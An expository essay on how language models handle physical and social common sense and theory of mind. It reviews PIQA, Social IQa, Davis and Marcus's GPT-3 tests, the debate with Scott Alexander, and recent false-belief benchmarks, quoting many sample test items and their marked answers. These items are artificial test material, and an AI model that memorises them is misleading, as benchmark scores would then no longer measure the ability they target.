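Language models learn from what people write, and people write some things down more often than others, a distortion called reporting bias. Bisk and colleagues argue that it is a particular problem for physical common sense, since hardly anyone writes that it is a bad idea to apply eyeshadow with a toothpick. They saw the same bias when collecting their questions. Workers asked to think of tasks and tools without prompting kept naming forks, knives, hammers and drills, and almost never shower curtains or sidewalk chalk, which they might also have at home. The team therefore sent them to Instructables first.

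Writers state motives much more often, which fits GPT's relatively better result on Social IQa, since GPT had learned from books. The 2022 survey *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models* also reports that BERT did better on questions whose answers contained emotional cues than on those that required spatial common sense.

Other evidence points the other way. The untrained GPT-2 XL did worse on ATOMIC than on ConceptNet, but Hwang and colleagues think this is because ConceptNet has many statements of the kind found in ordinary texts, such as that a mango is a fruit. They also note that among tests of common sense, GPT-3, a much larger model, did best on PIQA and one other. With enough text, a model apparently learns even the facts that writers rarely mention. Texts also leave out social facts. Sap and colleagues crowdsourced ATOMIC because they expected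 reporting bias to limit what a program could extract from existing texts.

### Several right answers

Text may supply more information about motives, but it is harder to check whether that information is correct. Anyone who doubts the answer about the hair net can test it on a vacuum cleaner. Nobody can observe Tracy's intention in the elevator, and the question has a clear answer only because the text says she pressed against Austin by accident, when she might otherwise have been flirting.

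The yelling example shows that one action can fit several intentions. Someone who yells to vent frustration may behave just like someone who yells to get attention, but the best response to each is different. Rashkin and colleagues add that a person who has just taken a test may feel relieved, stressed or both. Their workers agreed only moderately even about simpler matters, such as whether an action was intentional, averaging 0.45 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rashkin and colleagues accept this because they want a model to learn a range of likely answers rather than one correct label.

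A multiple-choice question needs a single correct answer. In Social IQa, this is the one that most of the workers who checked the question chose, and the team dropped questions without a majority. Agreement was higher here, at 0.70, partly because workers only had to choose between three answers. But a question on which three out of five people agree can count as much as one on which all five do, and a model that picks a minority answer is marked wrong. In one item, Alex beats the older and stronger Aubrey at arm wrestling, and the answer marked correct is that Alex will feel boastful. That is the best of the three choices because the other two suit the loser, but many winners would instead be surprised or feel sorry for Aubrey.

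This affects what the human scores mean. A model that scored well above 84.4 per cent on Social IQa would be better than people at predicting the majority's choice, which is not quite the same as understanding Alex. The gap between the human scores on the two tests may also be partly an effect of counting. PIQA's 94.9 per cent is for the majority answer of workers who had passed a qualifying test. If three people are each right 87 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right 95 per cent of the time:

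0.87³ + 3 × 0.87² × 0.13 = 0.95

PIQA also involves some opinion. One question asks how to make sure that all the clocks in a house are accurate. One answer is to have someone read a sundial and shout the time to another person who goes from clock to clock, and the other is to replace the wind-up clocks with digital ones. Both would work, and the correct answer is the one that most people would find less trouble.

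### Common sense in 141 language varieties

Storks and colleagues write that common sense should be roughly the same for all humans. The answer keys are a poor test of this claim because they mostly come from people who work for one American website. In a Winograd schema given by Kocijan and colleagues, Bob paid for Charlie's college, and Charlie now ignores the favour. Depending on the version, "he" is either very hurt, which must mean Bob, or very ungrateful, which must mean Charlie. The item works because college is expensive, and might work less well where it is nearly free. *Towards an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning* (2020) describes an attempt to build a counterpart to ATOMIC that takes account of culture.

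The largest study of such variation is more about objects than people. For *Global PIQA*, over 350 researchers from more than 65 countries wrote questions in their own languages, many of them about local food, clothes and customs. A second set, translated from English, has 103 questions that avoid local references. Some questions still could not be translated into every language. The organisers dropped one about melting and dissolving sugar after finding that at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. Questions about compass directions had to be removed from the set in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language that has no words for north, south, east and west.

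On the translated questions, the most accurate model scored 68 percentage points higher in its best language than in its worst. No model scored above 33 per cent in Ekpeye, where guessing among the four answers would give 25. These questions are about the same objects in every language, so the failures come mainly from the models' poor command of the language. The locally written questions give some evidence that the models also lack cultural knowledge. In Lingala, a Central African language, the best score fell from 92 per cent on the translated questions to 72 per cent on the local ones, even though the local ones have only two possible answers. However, the local sets vary in difficulty, and each has only 100 questions.

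Culture can therefore make both physical and social questions hard, but in different ways. A model may lack a fact about a Congolese dish that any cook in Kinshasa knows, but that fact is true wherever the dish is cooked. Whether Charlie owes Bob thanks for the college fees can depend on where they live, so no single answer key would be right everywhere.

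## Davis and Marcus's tests of GPT-3

The story of Bob and Charlie also appears in an open-ended test. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 the beginnings of short stories and judged how it continued them. In this story, Bob had paid for Charlie's college education, but Charlie acted as though he hadn't. GPT-3 added that Charlie was very disrespectful and Bob was very upset, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success.

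Davis and Marcus made 157 test runs of GPT-3 in August 2020. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague who had it, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts. They labelled a continuation a success if it was reasonable, a failure if it was clearly unreasonable, and flawed if it was nearly correct or barely possible. There were 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt at two temperature settings. At temperature 0, GPT-3 always outputs the most probable next word. At temperature 0.7, it raises each word's probability to the power 1/0.7, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and picks a word at random using these new probabilities. For example, if the next word is "remove" with probability 0.6 or "take" with probability 0.4, GPT-3 always writes "remove" at temperature 0. At temperature 0.7, the probabilities become 0.64 and 0.36, so it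 writes "take" about one time in three, and the rest of the story continues from that word. Summers-Stay's second setting also excluded the least likely words and discouraged repetition.

### A table, a bathing suit and a cat

In one of the physical prompts, you want to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining room table is wider than the doorway. At temperature 0, GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half. Marcus and Davis point out that the natural solution is to tip the table on its side or take off its legs. A table 100 cm wide and 75 cm high will not go through an 80 cm doorway upright, but it may fit on its side. Anyone who did need to remove the door would take it off its hinges, and removing only the top half would be pointless. A table saw also cannot cut a door that is still standing, because the saw is built into a work table. At temperature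 0.7, GPT-3 wrote that you would have to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis accepted.

In a social prompt, a defence lawyer getting dressed for court finds that his suit trousers are badly stained. However, his bathing suit is clean, stylish and expensive, and was a birthday present. At both settings, GPT-3 had him decide to wear the bathing suit to court. At temperature 0, a bailiff then escorts him to the courtroom without showing surprise. Marcus and Davis say that the bailiff would probably refuse to let him in, and that the judge might hold him in contempt. They suspect that the word "however" led GPT-3 to treat the bathing suit as a real alternative. A human novelist might take the same hint, but use it to write a comic scene.

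In the psychological prompt, two children, Chloe and Alexander, go for a walk. Both see a dog and a tree. Alexander also sees a cat and points it out to Chloe, who goes to pet it. In GPT-3's continuation at temperature 0, neither Chloe nor the cat was aware that Alexander had seen the cat. But Chloe must know that he saw it, because he showed it to her. The logic used for the muddy children can express this inference in a line or two, once somebody has supplied the rule that people can point out only what they have noticed. In the continuation at temperature 0.7, Chloe threw a rock at the cat and said she hated cats, which is implausible because she was going to pet it.

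Different wording could change the result. In another prompt, someone absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis (2020) report in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, their MIT Technology Review article about the tests, that GPT-3 correctly called the mixture safe when a long introduction explained the task and offered two answers. They argue that nobody can know in advance which wording will work, and that GPT-3 had learned how words go together and nothing about the world. They reject the more optimistic explanation that it had the knowledge and had failed only to use it. The correct answer does not settle whether GPT-3 had the knowledge, because a system with two options can be right by luck. However, the change in its answer shows that a single failure is weak evidence that a network lacks a piece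 of common sense, whether about drinks or about courtrooms.

### Successes by category

Marcus and Davis sorted the runs by the kind of reasoning required but published only overall totals. Counting the labels on their page gives these results for the three categories closest to the 2020 claim about objects and people:

| Category | Successes at temperature 0 | Successes at temperature 0.7 | All successes |
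|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 12 of 22 | 5 of 21 | 17 of 43 (40%) |
| Psychological | 8 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 12 of 22 (55%) |
| Social | 8 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 16 of 30 (53%) |

The physical score is the lowest, whereas we would expect it to be the highest if neural networks could model common sense about physical action but not about human interaction. Marcus and Davis put problems about space, such as fitting a plate into a box, in a separate category. GPT-3 succeeded in half of the 12 runs in that category, and adding them raises the physical score only to 42 per cent.

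However, Marcus and Davis warn that their totals are "essentially meaningless". They designed the prompts to be difficult for the language technology of the time. They also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used a version of GPT-3, and dropped any prompt that the game continued sensibly. They kept no record of what they dropped. Suppose they had written 40 prompts of each kind, and the game had handled 30 of the social ones but only 10 of the physical ones. They would have kept the 10 social and 30 physical prompts that the game failed, and comparing GPT-3's scores on these would conceal how much better it was at the social prompts. The selection could equally have concealed an advantage on the physical ones. Marcus and Davis say the collection is unsuitable as a benchmark and discourage using it to measure progress.

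They also kept many near-duplicates of a few stories, and removing these reverses the order of the two scores. Twenty of the 43 physical runs are about eating soup without a spoon or getting flour to bake bread, and six of these succeeded. Without them, the physical score rises to 11 of 23, or 48 per cent. Eight of the 30 social runs are about returning a lost wallet or pocketbook, and six of these succeeded. Without them, the social score falls to 10 of 22, or 45 per cent.

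The gap between physical and social reasoning also appears only at temperature 0.7. Some of the physical failures at that setting have little to do with physics. In one, GPT-3 correctly said to move the potatoes off the flour but added that someone had stolen the butter. In another, it wrote that a man who had stirred his lemonade with a cigarette decided to found the Cremation Association of North America.

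The categories also don't separate objects cleanly from people. In one of the physical failures, a diner asks a neighbour to share his spoon, which Marcus and Davis rejected because nobody does that in a restaurant. They classed a story about buying Jack a present he already has as social in their full results but as psychological in their article.

The labels may also favour stories about people. The table prompt has only a few sensible continuations, while a story about a person can go on in many ways. In one prompt, Edward has lost his job and longs to buy a sports car, but realises there is a problem. GPT-3 continued that he didn't have the money, and added that he was a pretty good guy. Marcus and Davis counted this as a success, although the added remark is as irrelevant as the stolen butter that had led them to mark a correct answer about potatoes as a failure. In other cases they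 were strict. At temperature 0.7, GPT-3 had Bob say he would take action if Charlie's rudeness continued. They called this a failure because they could not see what action he could take, although angry people often make vague threats.

The count therefore cannot show that GPT-3 was better at reasoning about people than about objects, but nothing in the collection suggests that objects were easier for it. Davis and Marcus, both critics of language models, were looking for failures everywhere when they assembled the collection.

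### The exchange with Scott Alexander

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, used these tests to argue that larger models would correct such mistakes. He had bet a reader that image generators would soon overcome their silly errors, and he saw the same pattern with language models, where Marcus would publish a list of failures and a bigger model would get most of them right within a year or two. Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 the prompts for the six failures in the Technology Review article. It solved the table problem by removing the legs, and it said that the clothes left at the dry cleaner's were still there. He scored it 4.5 out of 6.

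The prompt about the lawyer earned the half point. The newer model still sent him to court in his bathing suit, but added that this was not normally appropriate and suggested that he apologise. The complete failure was the story about Jack's present. When Penny says that Jack already has a top, meaning the toy, the intended continuation is that he will make the buyer take it back. GPT-3 continued that Jack would like a bottom. The model's clear mistakes were therefore about people, while it now solved the table problem, as Gavrilenko and Morozova would have predicted. But six prompts are far too few to establish a pattern.

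Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by running 80 prompts, nearly the whole collection excluding repeats, on the newer version. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen only from 45 to 50 per cent, although the answers were less bizarre and strayed less from the subject. They objected that Alexander could not have detected any decline, because he had tested only prompts that the old version got wrong. The newer version did do worse on some prompts. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three more join, there are seven, but the newer version answered five. In another prompt, Anna studies hard for a physics test while Lucy has fun with her friends. At temperature 0, the old version continued the story with Lucy doing worse, "not surprisingly", but the new one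 gave her the higher mark.

This comparison understates the improvement in one respect. The 2022 runs all used temperature 0.7, while the 45 per cent for 2020 combines runs at temperatures 0 and 0.7. The 2020 runs succeeded 48 times out of 82 at temperature 0 (59 per cent) but only 23 times out of 75 at 0.7 (31 per cent). The success rate at 0.7 therefore rose from 31 to 50 per cent, though the other settings were not identical.

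Sorting the 2022 prompts into the 2020 categories gives 9 successes out of 22 for physical reasoning (41 per cent), 8 out of 11 for psychological reasoning (73 per cent) and 8 out of 15 for social reasoning (53 per cent). Physical reasoning again has the lowest score, but the prompts are nearly the same as in 2020, so this result is hardly independent of the earlier one.

The newer version solved two of the three examples. It turned the table sideways, and it had Chloe step in a puddle because she wasn't looking where she was going. The puddle is a reasonable continuation, but it leaves open whether Chloe knows that Alexander saw the cat. Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, mentions about ten more runs with the same story, all correct, but doesn't print them. GPT-3 failed the lawyer example again, suggesting that the court might allow a bathing suit in very hot weather. In another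 social prompt, Tessa sensibly offers to adopt a dog that her friend has to give up because Katie is severely allergic to it. GPT-3 then made the dog and Katie best friends. This continuation fit Tessa's wishes well enough but ignored the allergy, which is a fact about Katie's body.

Marcus and Alexander then disagreed about what such mistakes prove. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted that the probability of a correct answer had gone up but saw no qualitative change, because the models still had no "cognitive models of the world". He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, declined the bet because he expected Marcus and Davis to win. He had asked a five-year-old the same kind of questions, and she got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3.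 Since a five-year-old is not missing part of her brain, he argued, silly answers do not show that a system lacks some essential component, as it may only have too little of an ability that grows with size. He gave a 66 per cent chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on such problems.

One child is a tiny sample, but her score shows that a list of mistakes isn't proof. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus replied that he had never claimed proof, only evidence that researchers should consider alternatives. He accepted two of Alexander's other bets. He also gave an 80 per cent chance that human-level AI would need to manipulate symbols, as logic-based programs do, whereas Alexander had implied 34 per cent.

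Marcus thought language models without symbolic components were weak at understanding both "the physical and psychological world", and Alexander expected larger models to do better at both. Neither suggested that networks had mastered objects and would fail only on people.

### GPT-4 and later models

In 2023 the LessWrong forum post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 had correctly answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's first article. Six came from the 2020 tests, including the ones about the table and the lawyer, and the rest came from Marcus's earlier criticism of GPT-2. Commenters worried that GPT-4 might have learned the answers, since the prompts had been public for years. Marcus and Davis had printed the right answers to many of the prompts GPT-3 failed, such as tipping the table on its side, although one commenter thought the published pages contained only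 GPT-3's bad continuations. Another commenter reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is better evidence, though from very few cases.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 2020 prompts on a model from 2025 or 2026. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists tests up to July 2025, but none after June 2022 repeats this collection. The closest substitute is *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a 2025 post that tried some of Marcus's newer questions on OpenAI's o1 model. o1 answered correctly, but the questions asked for tables of American states and the number of vowels in their names, so they don't test common sense about objects or people.

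## False-belief tests: answering questions about minds and acting on the answers

GPT-3's story about Chloe and the cat went wrong because the model failed to keep track of what one child knew about another. Psychologists have tested children's ability to do this since the 1980s, usually with a story in which somebody misses an important event. In the best-known version, the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child being tested then has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there.

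The test works because Sally is mistaken. Anne rightly believes that the marble is in the box, so a child could correctly report her belief just by saying where the marble is, without thinking about Anne. Doing the same for Sally would give the wrong answer.

### Forty stories and a transparent bag

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's latest language models did very well on false-belief tests. According to *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), he used 40 specially written tasks and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in the models. Tomer Ullman replied the same year that trivial changes to the stories made the models fail, and stress tests by Natalie Shapira and colleagues also suggested that the models relied on shortcuts. *ToMBench* (2024) calls this suspected reliance on shortcuts a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed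 to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues.

One of CogToM's own stories can be altered in the same way. Xiaogang and Xiaoming find a cabbage in a handbag. Xiaoming leaves, and Xiaogang moves the cabbage to a backpack. When Xiaoming returns, he will look in the handbag. But if both bags are made of clear plastic, Xiaoming can see the cabbage as he walks in and will go to the backpack. A model that relies on the usual pattern, in which someone leaves, an object moves and the person returns, would still answer "the handbag".

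A wrong answer to the altered story is good evidence that the model's earlier success came from the pattern. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot reason about beliefs, because answering correctly also requires knowing that people can see through clear plastic, which is physical common sense.

In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on five kinds of task. *Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) lists this study among several in which models such as GPT-4 came close to human performance. According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the leading models now seldom fail tests based on short stories of the Sally-Anne type, so researchers have turned to harder and more varied tests.

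### Forty-six kinds of question

CogToM has 8,513 multiple-choice questions of 46 kinds, most of them adapted from tests that psychologists designed for people. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the stories from examples, and human experts checked them. Tong and colleagues tested 22 models in Chinese and English, asking each question five times with the four options in different orders. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. Meta's Llama 2 models, released in 2023, scored between 45 and 55 per cent, while the best models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored over 80 per cent.

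The models did best on questions about emotions, desires and non-literal remarks such as sarcasm and white lies, where most scores were between 80 and 95 per cent. In one of these questions, Aunt Wang thinks a neighbour's dish tastes slightly off but tells him it is among the most delicious she has eaten. The model has to recognise that she is sparing his feelings. Other kinds of question were much harder, as this selection shows.

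| What the model has to work out | Average of the 22 models | Agreement between two human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| What someone will do after an interruption to their plans | about 95% | 100% |
| How much to explain to a reader who may not know the subject | over 70% | 86% |
| Which food to hand someone whose tastes differ from your own | about 60% | 100% |
| What someone who lacks one of the senses will think is happening | about 50% | 71% |
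| What someone on the other side of an object can see | under 30% | 94% |

The last column shows how often two people gave the same answer, which indicates how clear the questions are but isn't a human test score. Some of the models' mistakes may be due to flawed questions. In one example from the fourth row, a deaf onlooker watches someone turn over a rain stick, a hollow bamboo stem full of seeds. The answer marked correct, that the onlooker will take this for martial arts, isn't obvious.

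The questions about what others can see were clear to people, but the models did badly on them. In one, a die has pictures on its faces, with the sun on the side facing you. Theopposite sides are sun and snowflake, moon and umbrella, and star and cloud, and the model has to say what the person facing you sees. In another, there are objects at the four corners of a table, and the model has to describe the view from the left-hand side. The median score on these two kinds of question was about 20 per cent, which is worse than guessing. A score below chance suggests that the models favoured one of the wrong options. In the table question, one option is the view from the model's own position.

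The networks handled white lies well and had the most trouble working out where things are when seen from another side of a table, which is almost the opposite of what Gavrilenko and Morozova claimed in 2020. However, Tong and colleagues told the models to give only the letter of their answer. Working out the rotated view takes several steps, so the models might have done considerably better if allowed to write those steps down.

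Children usually come to understand what others like first, then what others know, and then hidden emotions. Several models showed the reverse pattern. An early Qwen model got 5 per cent on the food question, which psychologists devised for toddlers, and 71 per cent on hidden emotions. GPT-5.1 got 96 per cent on hidden emotions but only 62 per cent on questions about who has seen what. In one of those questions, Kazuha shows the people in a room a picture of a maple tree and says that there is treasure under it. Shogun leaves, Kokomi comes in, and Kazuha shows a second picture, of a cherry tree that also has treasure under it. Yoimiya sleeps through everything. The model must say who will dig under the maple tree, and the correct answer is Shogun and Ayaka, who was awake in the room throughout.

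The models also did worse on questions about false beliefs about beliefs than on questions about simple false beliefs. In one example, Anna spills water on Joe's shirt and goes to look for tissues. Through a crack in the door, she sees him dry it with a handkerchief. Joe doesn't know she saw him, so he thinks that she thinks the shirt is still wet. People found such questions difficult too. Two annotators agreed on 72 per cent of them, compared with 96 per cent for stories like the one about the cabbage.

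### How people score

*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares models directly with people. It presents stories in stages, with questions in between, and counts a story as correct only if every answer is right. In one story, Leo asks his mother for a race car, then shouts that he would prefer a robot, but the shop is noisy and she doesn't hear him. The race cars have sold out, so she buys him a robot and apologises that the toy he asked for was unavailable. When Leo opens the bag, he is surprised to find the robot. To explain his surprise, the model has to infer that Leo was wrong about what his mother believed he wanted.

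With text alone, people got 76 per cent of the stories right, GPT-5.4 got 87 and Claude Opus 4.7 got 93. Adding pictures raised the human score to 81 per cent but made little difference to these two models. Stories like Leo's were the hardest for people and for these two models. People got only 25 per cent of them right, and Opus 4.7 got 57 per cent without pictures and 29 with them. The two models are among the newest in the studies described here, although OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger ones since.

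People were still ahead on questions that experts wrote to defeat shortcuts. Wu and colleagues' ToMBench-Hard has 800 of these, many of which depend on what a character failed to notice. People got just under 90 per cent right, while OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 each got less than 61 per cent. Both models had scored 87 or 88 per cent on an easier public test. These models are older than Opus 4.7, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

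### What the harder tests measure

A language model that fails a long story may be unable to reason about beliefs, or it may have lost track of who was in the kitchen. To separate these possibilities, Yi and colleagues passed part of the work to a logic-based program. The language model first translates the story into a list of actions and statements such as "Mary is in the bathroom". The program then checks whether each action is possible and updates the situation, much as the situation calculus does when someone moves a cup. It also records what each person has seen and heard. The language model then uses this record to answer the question.

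The table shows how this affected the performance of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on three tests. The first two involve household activities. The third, *FANToM* (2023), uses conversations in which the participants have different information.

| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with the program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | 61.4% | 88.3% | 82.5% |
| MuMa-ToM | 41.8% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| FANToM | 45.3% | 78.5% | 87.5% |

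Yi and colleagues conclude that models fail these tests mostly because they misread the story or lose track of events, and less because they reason badly about beliefs. The improvement is impressive, but Yi and colleagues separate these skills too sharply. Recording who saw what is a large part of theory of mind, as the story of the maple tree shows, and the program did that for the model.

Some failures remained even when the record was correct. Yi and colleagues examined 40 wrong answers from the two household tests and attributed 27 to faulty reasoning about minds. In one, Karen opens a microwave, sees chips inside and leaves them there. GPT-4o concluded that she had been looking for chips. If she had been, she would presumably have taken them, which is the kind of inference that inverse planning makes.

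### Knowing what a partner thinks and using it

All these tests consist of questions. *Position* (2024) argues that such benchmarks are broken because they measure the wrong ability. They test "literal" theory of mind, which is the ability to state what others think, rather than "functional" theory of mind, which is the ability to adapt to them in action. Suppose a partner in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. A model that predicts "rock" has literal theory of mind, but it needs to play paper to show functional theory of mind. In simple games like this, models could be good at predicting and poor at playing, or the other way round. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this difference the "knowing-doing gap".

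Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested functional theory of mind with a game in which two copies of a model try to choose the same word without communicating. The solution is a Schelling point, a choice that stands out to both players because each expects the other to notice it. Each player has a profession. Suppose that one is a chef and the other a fisherman, and that the words are "oven", "net", "salmon" and "time". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other:

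- If both know each other's profession, they should choose "salmon", which suits both.
- If the chef knows that the other player is a fisherman, but the fisherman knows nothing about the chef, they should choose "net". The fisherman has no reason to think of ovens, and the chef should realise this.
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "time", because it has no connection with either.

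In every case, both players also know how much the other knows. That makes the information common knowledge, as the father's announcement did for the muddy children.

Rocca and colleagues ran 90 games with each of 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time when both players knew each other's profession and when only one did. Most of the other models did so only 20 to 30 per cent of the time when one player lacked information. Random choice would lead both players to the expected word one time in sixteen, so these results are better than chance but poor for a game with only four words. Usually, the better-informed player failed to consider what the other didn't know. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless instructed to think about the other player.

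This is weaker evidence about language models in general than it may seem. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only leading model in the study. The rest were much smaller, and those whose size is public had at most 31 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the lists of words, which may have helped it identify the word meant to suit both professions. The expected answer is also debatable when neither player knows anything about the other, because some people might reasonably think that "salmon" stands out more than "time".

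### Making someone believe something

In the Sally-Anne test, the person being tested plays no part in creating Sally's false belief. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) instead had a model create a given belief by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms, without verbal persuasion. For example, to make Liam believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby, the model can let him see it in the kitchen, send him out, and only then move it to the lobby. The plan fails if the model moves the machine while Liam is watching.

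Harder tasks involved beliefs about beliefs, or up to three goals at once. With several goals, a model had to avoid undoing one while working towards another. Slater and colleagues created 120 sets of goals and placed each in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception, for a total of 600 tasks. They tested six models and had 40 people attempt 15 tasks each.

GPT-5 completed about 80 per cent of the tasks and was the only model to do better than people. People did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than people, and two older, smaller Claude models did worst. People's results varied less from one setting to another than any model's. The comparison is not quite equal, since people used a click-and-drag display and had first passed two simple tasks of the same type. All six models now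 have stronger successors.

True beliefs were easier to create than false ones, for both people and models. To give Liam a true belief, the model only has to let him see the facts, whereas a false belief also requires hiding something from him. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on a false-belief task were about 0.16 times its odds on a true-belief task. At that ratio, if it succeeded on 90 per cent of true-belief tasks, it would succeed on about 59 per cent of false-belief tasks.

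Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions about who believed what. Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on a false-belief task were about eight times as high when it only had to answer questions as when it had to act. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. So not every language model is worse at acting than at answering, at least on small tasks in which nobody moves unless the model tells them to.

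### Household robots with secrets

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding setting, in which two or more agents work in a simulated house. Each knows something the others don't, none can enter every room, and each may send only a few messages. In one task, three agents have to put a picture frame on the correct cabinet. One knows which cabinet is correct but may not enter the kitchen, where it stands. Another knows where the frame is but may not go there. The third can carry the frame to the cabinet but knows neither fact.

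The 300 tasks require up to three layers of knowledge, such as one agent knowing that a second knows that a third knows something. A logic-based planner checks that each task has a solution. It treats "agent 1 knows that the bowl is on the table" as an ordinary fact, which becomes true when agent 1 sees the bowl there or receives a message about it. Juneja and colleagues also discarded any task that the agents could not complete even when they all knew everything, so the remaining tasks should be difficult because of who knows what, not because of the household environment.

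A task counts as complete when every object is in the right place and state. At the end, each agent also answers a question about what another agent knows. The table shows the average success rates, in percent, for acting and for answering. These rates are consistent with 40 tasks in each group and three attempts at each task.

| Model | Standard tasks: acting | Standard tasks: answering | Hard tasks: acting | Hard tasks: answering |
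|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model completed any hard task on all three attempts, although the models answered 45 per cent of the questions about those tasks correctly. The lack of three successes in a row adds little to what the average success rates already show. If every task is equally hard, a model that succeeds 6.7 per cent of the time has only a 0.03 per cent chance (0.067³) of succeeding three times in a row.

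The gap between the average scores for acting and answering also almost disappears on the standard tasks, where both Gemini models acted better than they answered. Three models had incomplete runs, with missing attempts counted as failures, but leaving those models out still gives 28 per cent for acting and 27 for answering. Part of the gap on the hard tasks may come from how Juneja and colleagues made them. A program wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and 90 per cent of the examples for the hard group were tasks that leading models had failed to carry out, compared with 80 per cent for the standard group. This favours tasks that are difficult to carry out, but not necessarily ones with difficult questions.

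The main results include no human scores, so it is unclear how often people would succeed with so few messages. Juneja and colleagues studied 40 of the models' failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In the task with the picture frame, the agent that knew the right cabinet spent 15 turns on other jobs without telling anyone. Its partners guessed, put the frame on the wrong cabinet and used up their messages confirming to each other that it was in place. The first agent eventually sent the information, but too late. In another task, an agent opened a fridge and never mentioned it to a partner who needed to know.

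Some of the supposed failures are harder to classify. In one task, the agents shared the goal of having a fridge open, but one agent also had a private goal of having it closed. That agent told the others about the conflict in its first message, and a partner replied that it had the same private goal. Juneja and colleagues count this as a mistake because it gave away a strategic advantage, though many people would call it honesty.

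EnactToM gives the 2020 claim some support, because agents that could do the physical work with full information failed when the information was divided among them. But the simulation makes the physical work unusually easy. An agent places a frame on a cabinet with a single command, without having to grip the frame or keep it from falling.

### From a right answer to a right action

The agent that knew about the cabinet might well have answered correctly if somebody had asked, "Does your partner know where the frame goes?" It would have learned from the question that its partner's knowledge mattered. In the house, it had to notice this by itself while it was busy with something else. It also had to keep track of what the others knew, which could change with every message and every trip to another room. Then it had to decide whom to tell and what to say before its partners guessed.

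Small weaknesses at each stage can add up. Suppose an agent has an 80 per cent chance of noticing that a belief matters, an 80 per cent chance of tracking the belief correctly and an 80 per cent chance of choosing the right action. If the three chances are independent, it will do the right thing in 51 per cent of cases (0.8³). If a task requires it to do the right thing four times, it will succeed only about 7 per cent of the time, although it would answer 80 per cent of direct questions about beliefs correctly.

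Physical common sense also depends on noticing, as when the robot waiter has to spot the cockroach in the glass. The dead cockroach stays where it is, so the robot can look again, but an agent cannot observe a partner's belief, which may change while the partner is in another room.

### Shared mechanisms inside the models

Behavioural tests don't show whether a model passes by using a general ability or a collection of unrelated tricks. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence by comparing theory of mind with pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. For example, someone who remarks that the room is cold may be asking you to close the window. If a model uses the same mechanism to interpret that remark as to track Sally's false belief, its scores on the two kinds of task should rise and fall together.

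They tested 48 openly available models, with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters, on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatic ones. The correlation between the two scores was 0.68, so differences in one score account for about 46 per cent of the variation in the other (0.68²). After allowing for size and training, a model's theory-of-mind score predicted its pragmatic score better than its results on two general language tests did, which suggests that the correlation doesn't simply reflect better models being better at everything.

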